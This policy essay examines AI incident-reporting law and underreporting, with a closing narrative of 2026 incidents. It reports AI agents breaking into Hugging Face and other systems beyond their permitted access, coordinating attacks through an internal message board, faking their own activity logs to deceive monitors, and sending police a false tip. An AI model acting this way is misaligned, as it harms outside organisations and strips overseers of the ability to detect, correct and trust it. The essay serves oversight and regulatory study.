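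Congress has not settled the question either. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another proposal would let the secretary of commerce seek evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions. That could produce useful documents, but officials would have to know what to request.

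### The company sees the event and judges it

All these duties rely on the developer to decide whether an event meets the threshold, and the developer is usually the only party that sees the event. The state reporting forms require "the reasons the incident qualifies", so a company that thinks an incident doesn't qualify has nothing to fill in. The agency can't review that decision because it never learns of it.

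The fourth item in the state definition leaves the most room for judgment. Suppose an agent alters a log so that its developer won't see that it skipped a safety check. Engineers might call this deception or a shortcut that happened to affect the log. They would then have to decide whether it showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Honest people could disagree, and the company's lawyers would have reasons to prefer the milder reading.

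In a hypothetical case, a developer's agents cross a limit 200 times a year, and the company notices 60% of these events.

| | Current threshold | Current threshold, perfect compliance | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Company notices | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Company judges reportable | 6 (5%) | 6 (5%) | 60 (50%) |
| Company reports | 5.7 (95%) | 6 (100%) | 57 (95%) |

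Larger fines for failing to report could add at most 0.3 reports a year, while a lower reporting threshold would add about 51. Neither change would reveal the 80 events that the company missed.

In a July 2026 review of open problems in how companies and governments handle AI incidents, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were mostly problems that somebody could notice, such as a service not working properly. If an agent's misconduct leaves the service running normally, there may be nobody to report what the monitors miss.

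The review also notes that nobody has established whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. An agent might mislead its monitors slightly in 400 separate runs, none of which shows a materially increased risk by itself. A company that examined the runs one at a time could conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report. Regulators would learn much more if the law required companies to consider related events together.

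As a check, all three states let members of the public report critical safety incidents. These could include a company whose network an agent has entered. New York and Illinois also require large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must send these summaries whether or not they admit that an incident has occurred. But developers write the summaries too, so an agency would need someone who could notice what was missing.

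Governments without a frontier developer of their own have less access to evidence of AI harms. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules on general-purpose AI in twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, as of July 2026. They counted provisions on incident reporting, risk assessment, evaluation and prohibited uses, and found that only 22% were in binding law. Reporting duties mostly used channels from older regimes, so they fell on businesses that use AI rather than on the companies that build the models. A bank may be able to tell its regulator that a chatbot gave customers wrong answers, but it cannot know whether the developer saw the same behavior months earlier.

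### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, responds to these gaps. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies, firms that agents had broken into, and government evaluators. California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold. The table compares GovAI's recommendations with the current rules.

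| Recommendation | Current position |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | States cover only certain deception by a model; the EU definition requires harm |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | States include them only if the event meets their narrow definition; the EU position is unclear |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | Neither the states nor the EU require one |
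| Require more reliable attribution of agents | The state laws have no such rule |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Federal practices recommend keeping evidence, but are voluntary |
| Pilot safe harbors for candid, early reports | States keep reports out of public-records requests but do not shield them in court |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | States will publish annual summaries; New York may add rules on information after an incident |

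The first two would help most with the problem of judgment, because they leave a company fewer grounds for not reporting. A company can more easily decide whether an agent left its test environment than whether it materially increased catastrophic risk. Borderline cases would remain, and Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an open problem. The federal wording, a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk, gives companies a better test than the definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which covers events that caused real-world harm or could have done so. Almost any error by a powerful agent could have caused harm in some circumstances.

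When an AI agent breaks into a server, the server's owner may be unable to tell which company built or was running the agent. If agents could be reliably identified, the owner could report the break-in to the right authority, and an agency would no longer depend on the developer to come forward. Identification would not help with events that stay inside the developer's own systems.

Independent investigations would give agencies a second opinion about what went wrong, but only after somebody reports the event. They would also be of little use without preserved data. If the company has deleted its logs, investigators may be unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not support such an investigation. Keeping more logs can put users' privacy at risk, however, since logs can contain private conversations.

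### Would more reports overwhelm the agency?

Including near misses could bring in more reports than the agency can handle. Sidhu and colleagues accept that a wider duty may burden both companies and authorities, especially if staff must read each report. Some scholars they cite still favor reporting every incident and near miss, however minor, because harms that seem trivial individually can add up to serious ones.

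Evidence about the likely number of reports is limited. A small team could easily read reports of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California. But Schwab and colleagues mention that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten evaluation runs. If developers do thousands of comparable runs a year, near misses could also number in the thousands.

If an agency received 5,000 reports a year and a full review took 80 hours, reviewing them all would take 400,000 hours, or about 235 people working 1,700 hours each. If staff instead spent half an hour sorting each report and fully reviewed only the most worrying 2%, they would need 2,500 hours for sorting and 8,000 for reviews, or slightly more than six people's work. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the objection is mainly an argument for sorting reports well.

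In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat this sorting, or triage, as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also think the state will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The two aims conflict if the state just asks for more reports, but less so if it asks for better ones. Michael Chen, a co-author, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

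Someone who triages a report in half an hour sees only what the company wrote, and California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved. A company could describe a serious deception as a logging error, and the reader would misclassify it. Misleading descriptions would be harder to give if companies had to answer standard questions, such as whether the agent left its permitted environment, whether it concealed anything, how long it ran before someone noticed and whether the same thing had happened before. Software could then group similar answers from different companies.

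The agency could also vary the deadline by severity, so that developers might report serious incidents within 72 hours and near misses in a quarterly batch. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. Making near-miss reports voluntary would reduce the volume of reports further, but it would again let companies choose whether to report, which reporting laws were meant to prevent.

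### Lawsuits and safe harbors

A second objection is that companies fear their reports will be used against them in court. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, which safeguards fell short and what engineers knew at the time. Investigators need this information to prevent a repetition, but a plaintiff or prosecutor also needs it to win a case. The fear is reasonable, because the states that sued OpenAI in October relied partly on the company's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in.

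A simple inequality shows when this fear would keep a company silent. Let *F* be the fine for not reporting, *p* the chance that the authorities discover the omission, and *L* the extra legal costs that the company expects if it reports. A company that cared only about money would report when:

p × F > L

With a fine of $1 million and a 30% chance of discovery, a company that doesn't report an incident faces an expected fine of $300,000. If reporting would add $5 million (an invented figure) to its expected legal costs, staying silent is cheaper, and would be even if discovery were certain.

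A safe harbor reduces *L* by promising that a company will not face certain legal consequences for reporting if it does so promptly and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. For a voluntary system, it proposes that developers pay money in advance and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

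Legislators could also make concealment more expensive. If a company that hid an incident faced another $20 million in damages when the truth came out, the expected cost of hiding it would rise to 0.3 × $21 million, or $6.3 million, and reporting would be cheaper even without a safe harbor. But if only a few employees know about an event, the chance of discovery, *p*, may be close to zero, and even an enormous penalty would have little effect.

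The case against safe harbors is that if a report could never serve as evidence, an injured person might lose the best proof that the company was careless. A narrower version would protect the report but not the facts in it, so a court could still order the company to hand over its logs. Victims would lose less evidence, but companies would also get less protection, since the logs might be as damaging as the report.

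This conflict is much weaker for near misses because there is no victim yet, so they are a sensible place to start. But if a company reports a near miss, does nothing about it and later hurts someone in the same way, the victim would want to use the report to prove that the company knew about the problem. A legislature could deal with this by ending the protection if the company failed to fix the problem, which would link GovAI's safe harbor to its proposal for follow-up. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which seems right because nobody yet knows how many extra reports a safe harbor would produce.

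Companies will also consider who reads their reports. In Illinois, reports go directly to the attorney general, who can seek penalties. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to the attorney general, and California's may pass them to other parts of government. A developer might be more open with an agency that can't punish it, but such an agency would have to rely on others to act.

### What the receiving agency can do

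California's Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a developer and may review reports from the public. It can forward reports to the governor, the legislature, federal authorities or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The law's reporting section gives it no power to demand logs, order an outside investigation or make a company stop using a model. If a report is vague, the office can ask for more detail, but it would need another authority, such as the attorney general, to compel an answer.

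New York gave its office more freedom to act. The office can write its own rules, including rules that require developers to provide further information after an incident, and large developers must pay its running costs. The EU's AI Office is in the strongest position because it can demand documents and request access to a model. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in insufficient and opened an investigation.

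Reports can also help people outside the agency, because all three states must publish yearly summaries. California's first is due to the legislature on January 1, 2027, under *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, while New York's start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. California's summary must combine the incidents and remove names, and it may not reveal anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. With so few frontier developers, even a short description could identify the company involved, so the office may have to leave out the details that other developers would find most useful.

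The first summary may contain little. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met the state definition by the end of November. If the summary lists no incidents, legislators will not know whether none occurred, whether companies failed to notice them, or whether companies noticed many and judged that none qualified.

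## How much required reporting misses

A list of reports can't show how many events are missing from it. To find out, someone has to search for the same kind of event in another way and check how many of those they find are on the list. Medical researchers have done this for decades to measure *underreporting*, the share of real events that never enter a reporting system.

### Harm to hospital patients

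*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, compares hospitals' incident reports with an independent review of patients' records. The inspector general randomly sampled 780 people who had left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. Physicians reviewed the 420 cases that an initial screening for warning signs had flagged, and found 302 events in which care had harmed a patient.

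The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured these events. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40 (14%). The systems had captured only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability.

Every hospital that answered had a reporting system. According to administrators, staff probably didn't think of 62% of the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually do report. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. Administrators worried that such gaps steer safety work toward falls, which happen at one moment, and away from problems like blood clots, which develop slowly. Reports about AI could similarly lead a regulator to focus on sudden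 failures rather than on a model that slants its advice a little every day.

HHS OIG's follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), traced 299 harm events among 770 patients from October 2018, and hospitals responded about 266 of them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems and that the inspector general couldn't tell whether another 16% were. The share missed had therefore fallen from 86% to between 49% and 65%.

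Some of that improvement may have come from the follow-up including other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. Hospitals most often caught events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, so they may have become better at finding events without staff reporting many more of them. Hospitals were still no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

A hospital that has captured an event may still not tell the authorities. In a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), the HHS inspector general checked the 94 captured events against state rules and those of CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Hospitals were required to report 15 of the events but reported 5 of those. Two of the events they left out had contributed to patients' deaths. Hospitals also voluntarily reported 7 other events.

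Fifteen is a small sample, so the true reporting rate could be from about 12% to 62% (an exact 95% confidence interval). The inspector general also counted an event as unreported when the hospital didn't know whether it had been reported. But one in three is probably still too high, because the memo excludes events that hospitals never captured. If 16% of all 266 events were reportable, the same share as among captured events, hospitals reported only 12% of about 42 reportable events.

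The 2008 sample supports the same conclusion. States required reports on 35 of the 293 events, and hospitals reported 3 events in all. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* found that hospitals' own systems had missed most of the events that states required them to report. Heavier penalties for withholding known events would therefore have produced few of the missing reports.

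### Harmful drug reactions

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers collected data intensively to find harmful drug reactions, which made it possible to see how many had reached the official reporting system. The median underreporting rate was 94%, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%.

These rates lead to very different estimates of the true number of reactions. If 94% of reactions go unreported, a regulator should multiply the number of reports by about 17. At 82% the multiplier is less than 6, and at 98% it is 50. A regulator who knows only the average rate for medicine therefore can't reliably correct the count for one drug, let alone for one AI model.

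It is also unclear how much more likely serious reactions are to be reported. In five studies of general practice, underreporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was still 95% for serious reactions.

Health professionals mostly make these reports by choice. A legal duty might produce more of them, but the hospitals had one and still missed most of what they should have reported. A new law also wouldn't by itself change what professionals know and believe about reporting, and García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, note that a 2009 review had tied underreporting strongly to both.

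### Crashes of automated cars

NHTSA, the American vehicle safety agency, has more than five years of mandatory reports about an AI product. Its standing order, first issued in 2021, covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Companies that NHTSA names must report certain crashes if either system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

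NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives a company five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an airbag, or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing, and companies must report many crashes with only property damage monthly. Each violation can cost up to $27,874 per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

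The order leaves companies less room for judgment than the state laws on frontier models do. An engineer can see whether an airbag went off without estimating catastrophic risk. The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the alleged facts from any source, even a news story, and the company can't delay its report until it has verified them.

Companies can only report the crashes they learn about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that Level 2 cars are generally privately owned and that some models send their makers little or no crash data. A manufacturer with good remote data may therefore report more crashes than one that relies on customers to tell it about them. NHTSA also doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone.

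Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* gives two examples involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later when federal investigators contacted the company. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it hadn't designed that program to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies to look for crashes if they are technically able to. That would close much of the reporting gap, although a manufacturer could avoid the duty by not building the ability.

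In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla had to file those reports within one or five days of learning of a crash, according to Shepardson (2025), in *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*. A report filed months after a crash may still be on time, because the company may have only just learned of the crash. NHTSA has to find out when Tesla knew, and Tesla holds most of the evidence.

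NHTSA had dropped the one-day deadline in June 2025, two months before it opened the audit. The agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that NHTSA staff often didn't follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies call the agency directly about noteworthy crashes. The change seems reasonable, but NHTSA now relies more on companies to decide which crashes it hears about first.

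### What Cruise left out

A company can also report on time but leave out the most important fact. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's written report to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging, although employees already knew about it.

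California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the full video, received it on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise insisted that it had shown officials the whole video the day after the crash. A law firm Cruise hired later concluded that employees had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud.

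Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA. The NHTSA penalty was only about 1% of the current maximum for a related series of violations. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise much more than these penalties, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

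A study that only counted crashes would have classed this one as reported. California officials discovered the omission because the car had recorded video and they talked to another agency.

### AI medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries involving their medical devices, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues studied 823 AI devices and found 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023.

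A system for identifying microbes, with 319 reports, and a blood glucose monitor, with 275, together accounted for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues caution that these manufacturers may be unusually diligent about reporting. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023, found that only 5.2% had reported adverse events, a lower rate than for devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or their errors may be harder to recognize.

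Also, 32% of the reports omit the date of the event, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and none give the location. Manufacturers classified two events as deaths, both involving the glucose monitor, but the written accounts don't suggest that the monitor caused either one. In another case, a patient was wrongly cleared after an AI heart analysis and later needed urgent treatment. The company filed this as an injury and then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

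The FDA first developed this system for hardware such as stents and hip implants. The person filing a report classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. A broken part fits these categories well because an engineer can examine the device and find the fault. But if software estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may be working correctly, because one in five patients given an accurate 80% estimate should be healthy.

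Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that reports an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 are ill. Together, the results show that the device is badly miscalibrated. Even ten patients could be enough to show this, because if the 80% figure were right, the chance that three or fewer of them were ill would be less than 1 in 1,000. But a doctor who sees only one of these patients has no malfunction to report, so there are no reports for a later analysis to combine.

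The same problem arises if a device works well on average but poorly for one group of patients, or gets worse when a hospital starts using it on a different population. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it without filing a report. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on how their devices perform and where hospitals use them. Performance data would also be more useful than incident reports for a chatbot that slants its advice, because each answer might be defensible by itself.

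### Estimating what two lists both miss

The hospital studies needed physicians to read hundreds of records. A regulator that can't do anything similar may still be able to estimate the number of unseen events if it has two incomplete lists from independent sources. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations. The formula is:

total = (first list × second list) / overlap

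In a hypothetical year, AI companies report 30 incidents. Outside records, such as those of firms whose networks AI agents have entered, contain 20. Six incidents appear in both, so the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 6 = 100.

The companies reported 6 of the 20 incidents that outsiders recorded, or 30%. If they report the same share of all incidents, their 30 reports are 30% of about 100 incidents. The two lists contain 44 different incidents (30 + 20 − 6), which leaves about 56 that nobody outside the companies has seen.

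The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only six matches out of 20. The exact 95% confidence interval for the companies' reporting rate is about 12% to 54%, which puts the total between about 55 and 250.

The formula also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This is often untrue of serious incidents because they are widely noticed. The table shows how the same 30 reports, 20 outside records and 6 matches could come from many more incidents than the formula estimates.

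| | Real incidents | Company reports | Outside records | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Minor | 200 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 220 | 30 | 20 | 6 |

The formula works within each row, giving 10 × 10 / 5 = 20 serious incidents and 20 × 10 / 1 = 200 minor ones. Applying it to the totals gives only 100, less than half the true number of 220. Five of the six matches are serious incidents, which companies report half the time, so the companies appear to report 30% of all incidents when they really report 14%. The regulator would think it had missed 56 incidents when it had missed 176.

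It could avoid this error by making a separate estimate for each level of severity. But the estimate for minor incidents would then depend on a single match. A second match would have cut that estimate from 200 to 100.

Real data suggest that the bias exists but varies. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British hospital records with voluntary reports of 20 types of drug reaction. Underreporting appeared to be less common for fatal reactions, whereas severity made no difference in the American hospital studies. For some types of reaction, voluntary reports outnumbered hospital cases by as much as 30%. The hospital records were evidently incomplete too, so a regulator shouldn't assume a second list is complete.

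What appears on one list can also affect what appears on another. If a company learns of an incident from an outsider and then reports it, as Ford did after the San Antonio crash, the overlap grows and the estimate becomes too low. If companies don't have to report what somebody else has already reported, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. In 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information, because it had found that duplicates added little to investigations and sometimes caused confusion. Duplicate reports from business partners were never independent of each other, but the agency could use them to check one company's reporting against another's.

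Finally, the estimate excludes incidents that could not have appeared on either list. If an agent misleads its developer's monitors and never touches anyone else's systems, neither the company nor an outsider will record the incident.

### Designs that raise reporting

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, compares reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Wei and Heim call aviation's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System the gold standard for voluntary reporting. Since 1975 it has received over two million reports from aviation workers, including many about near misses.

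NASA runs the system because it doesn't regulate airlines. It removes details that would identify the person reporting, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. These features plausibly explain why the system has received two million reports, but the reporting rate is unknown because nobody knows how many near misses went unreported.

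Wei and Heim cite a better figure for collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. One study found that 91% of them reach the FAA's systems. One central system supplies most of the reports, and at least ten others fill gaps. Air traffic staff provide 7% of all reports and add information to another 7%. Having several channels probably helps, and it also helps that a bird strike is hard to mistake for anything else.

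Near misses are valuable partly because there are so many of them. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A system that accepts only reports of serious harm would give regulators very few cases to learn from.

Legal duties to report seem to work best for serious events that a company already knows about. According to one analysis, about 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from device manufacturers, which must send them. But the wording of the duty matters. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report thefts even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole later received 13% fewer consumer complaints about breaches, perhaps because companies took more care.

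Protection from lawsuits may encourage reports too. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports, though they might not do as they said. Wei and Heim find that few systems are meant both for learning from incidents and for punishing those responsible, and suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

Copying a successful reporting system doesn't guarantee reports. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential system modeled on aviation's, and NASA ran both. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

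### Where frontier AI differs

Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary system would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Labor unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs, but AI companies have almost no unions. General-purpose models also cause harm in many industries, so no single agency would be the obvious place to report it. And if a regulator became as close to AI companies as the FAA is to airlines, it might start to serve the AI companies' interests.

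The hospital studies would also be hard to repeat for AI. They worked because nurses and doctors write down what happens to every patient, and an inspector general could get those notes and have independent physicians read them. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is its developer's logs. If a regulator can't read them, it can only compare the company's reports with what outsiders happened to notice.

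A pilot who nearly hits another plane knows it and has every reason to want the cause fixed, but when an AI agent nearly causes an accident in the middle of the night, there may be no human witness to report it.

Serious events in hospitals and on roads are usually at least as noticeable as minor ones, but an AI model may hide its misconduct. If it is good at deceiving its monitors, the most serious cases may be the least likely to appear on any list of incidents. Comparing two lists wouldn't correct for that, and the number of reports could fall because a model had become better at deception.

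## How the frontier AI incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into computer systems that nobody had meant them to access. Victims, outside researchers and the developers themselves made these cases public, sometimes months later. The public did not first learn of any of the cases below through a legally required report.

| Event | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When an authority knew | Was a report required? |
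|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | July 20, with warning signs from late May | Law enforcement by July 16, without a culprit; OpenAI also told the EU | California: no. EU: disputed |
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April | Anthropic, searching old test records | After July 23 | EU had documents from Anthropic by October | California: no. EU: disputed |
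| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | From May 24 | Outside researchers in late August, unless OpenAI did earlier | Reportedly weeks before September 5 | European Commission, by September 7 | California: no. EU: unclear |
| OpenAI's agents use the RubyGems software registry | May | Outside researchers, by mid-September | Unclear | EU AI Office, by September 18 | EU: unclear |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | July | Anthropic | Late September | Philadelphia police, early October | Probably not |
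| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications | By October | Anthropic made it public | By October | By October | Probably not |

At least half of these events began before the attack on Hugging Face but became public only after that attack made people look for other incidents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had already detected and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

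The most detailed account of OpenAI's side of the incident is the technical report it published on August 26. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and the agents concluded that Hugging Face might have the answers. Between July 11 and 13, they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model it sells.

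OpenAI did not know the attack had come from its own systems when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had exposed any of its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, based on a conference talk by OpenAI staff. On July 19 OpenAI received an alert that agents were attacking its own research network. While investigating the next day, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on a third company's platform, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records of the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

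Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without help, since that server name was in its records. But Hugging Face is a technology company with a security team that could reconstruct the intrusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. A small business without such a team might have noticed only that its website was slow.

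Even Hugging Face could see only its own side of the incident, because a victim's logs record what an intruder did but not what task it had been given or how it reasoned about that task. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on OpenAI to release the agents' full execution traces for independent research, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

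### Three earlier warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been leaving each other notes on an internal software service, which gradually turned into a message board. Mission Local, citing an outside review, reports that around 1,200 agents found the board and 700 of them joined the attack.

Around May 26 an internal team observed an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using such a board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity crashed the software service, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. According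 to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't understand the significance of the message board.

In terms of the four-step product, OpenAI noticed three times and failed to connect what it saw. No outside agency had a chance to do better, because no law made these events reportable. Suppose a law had required a report on each as a near miss, under either of the deadlines that American states have chosen:

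| What staff saw | Date | Report due under a 72-hour deadline | Report due under a 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and forbidden internet access | About May 26 | May 29 | June 10 |
| Suspicious network activity traced to a hacking test | June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| Administrator-level takeover of an internal service | July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |

Under a 72-hour deadline, all three reports would have reached the agency before the agents took over any of Hugging Face's systems on July 11. Only the report on the first and vaguest sign would have arrived before then if the deadline had been 15 days, and the report on the most alarming sign would have arrived on the day OpenAI worked out what had happened.

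A faster deadline would not necessarily have prevented the attack. An official who received the third report on July 8 would have had only three days to see more in it than OpenAI's own responders had. But three such reports from one company in six weeks might have prompted a regulator to call, and that call might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the message board. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

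Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to that admission, but it is still unclear who at OpenAI knew what. The outside reviewers, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. Mission Local reported that their review covered June 26 to July 13, while Fortune (2026) reported July 7 to 13. Either way, it left out the sighting in May.

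### Did OpenAI have to report it?

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

KQED gives two reasons. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason is much stronger. As described earlier, the exclusion is in the part of the definition about a model deceiving its developer and covers tests designed to bring out such deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local, describing METR's findings, also reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving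 the people who monitor them. The message board first appeared in May during ordinary training, when one task was to fill in a spreadsheet.

To count as a critical safety incident, the faked logs would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their review, so the state may have decided the question without knowing about the logs. If so, it had to judge the incident by the company's first description of it.

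State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the incident would have fallen under SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Nobody can test that claim now, and Wiener has an interest in it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

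In August, OpenAI asked California to go further and require by law that companies monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. One expert quoted there thinks the request may also serve to burden smaller competitors, which would find such monitoring harder to afford. Even if it does, the proposal addresses the right weakness, because a duty to report does nothing about events that nobody at the company is watching for. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also take the attack as evidence that the rules on sharing information need to improve.

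European law is harder to apply. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required it to, although the duty may not cover future incidents. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) cites the Act's exemption for testing before release, which would weigh against a duty to report. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how the rules apply when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

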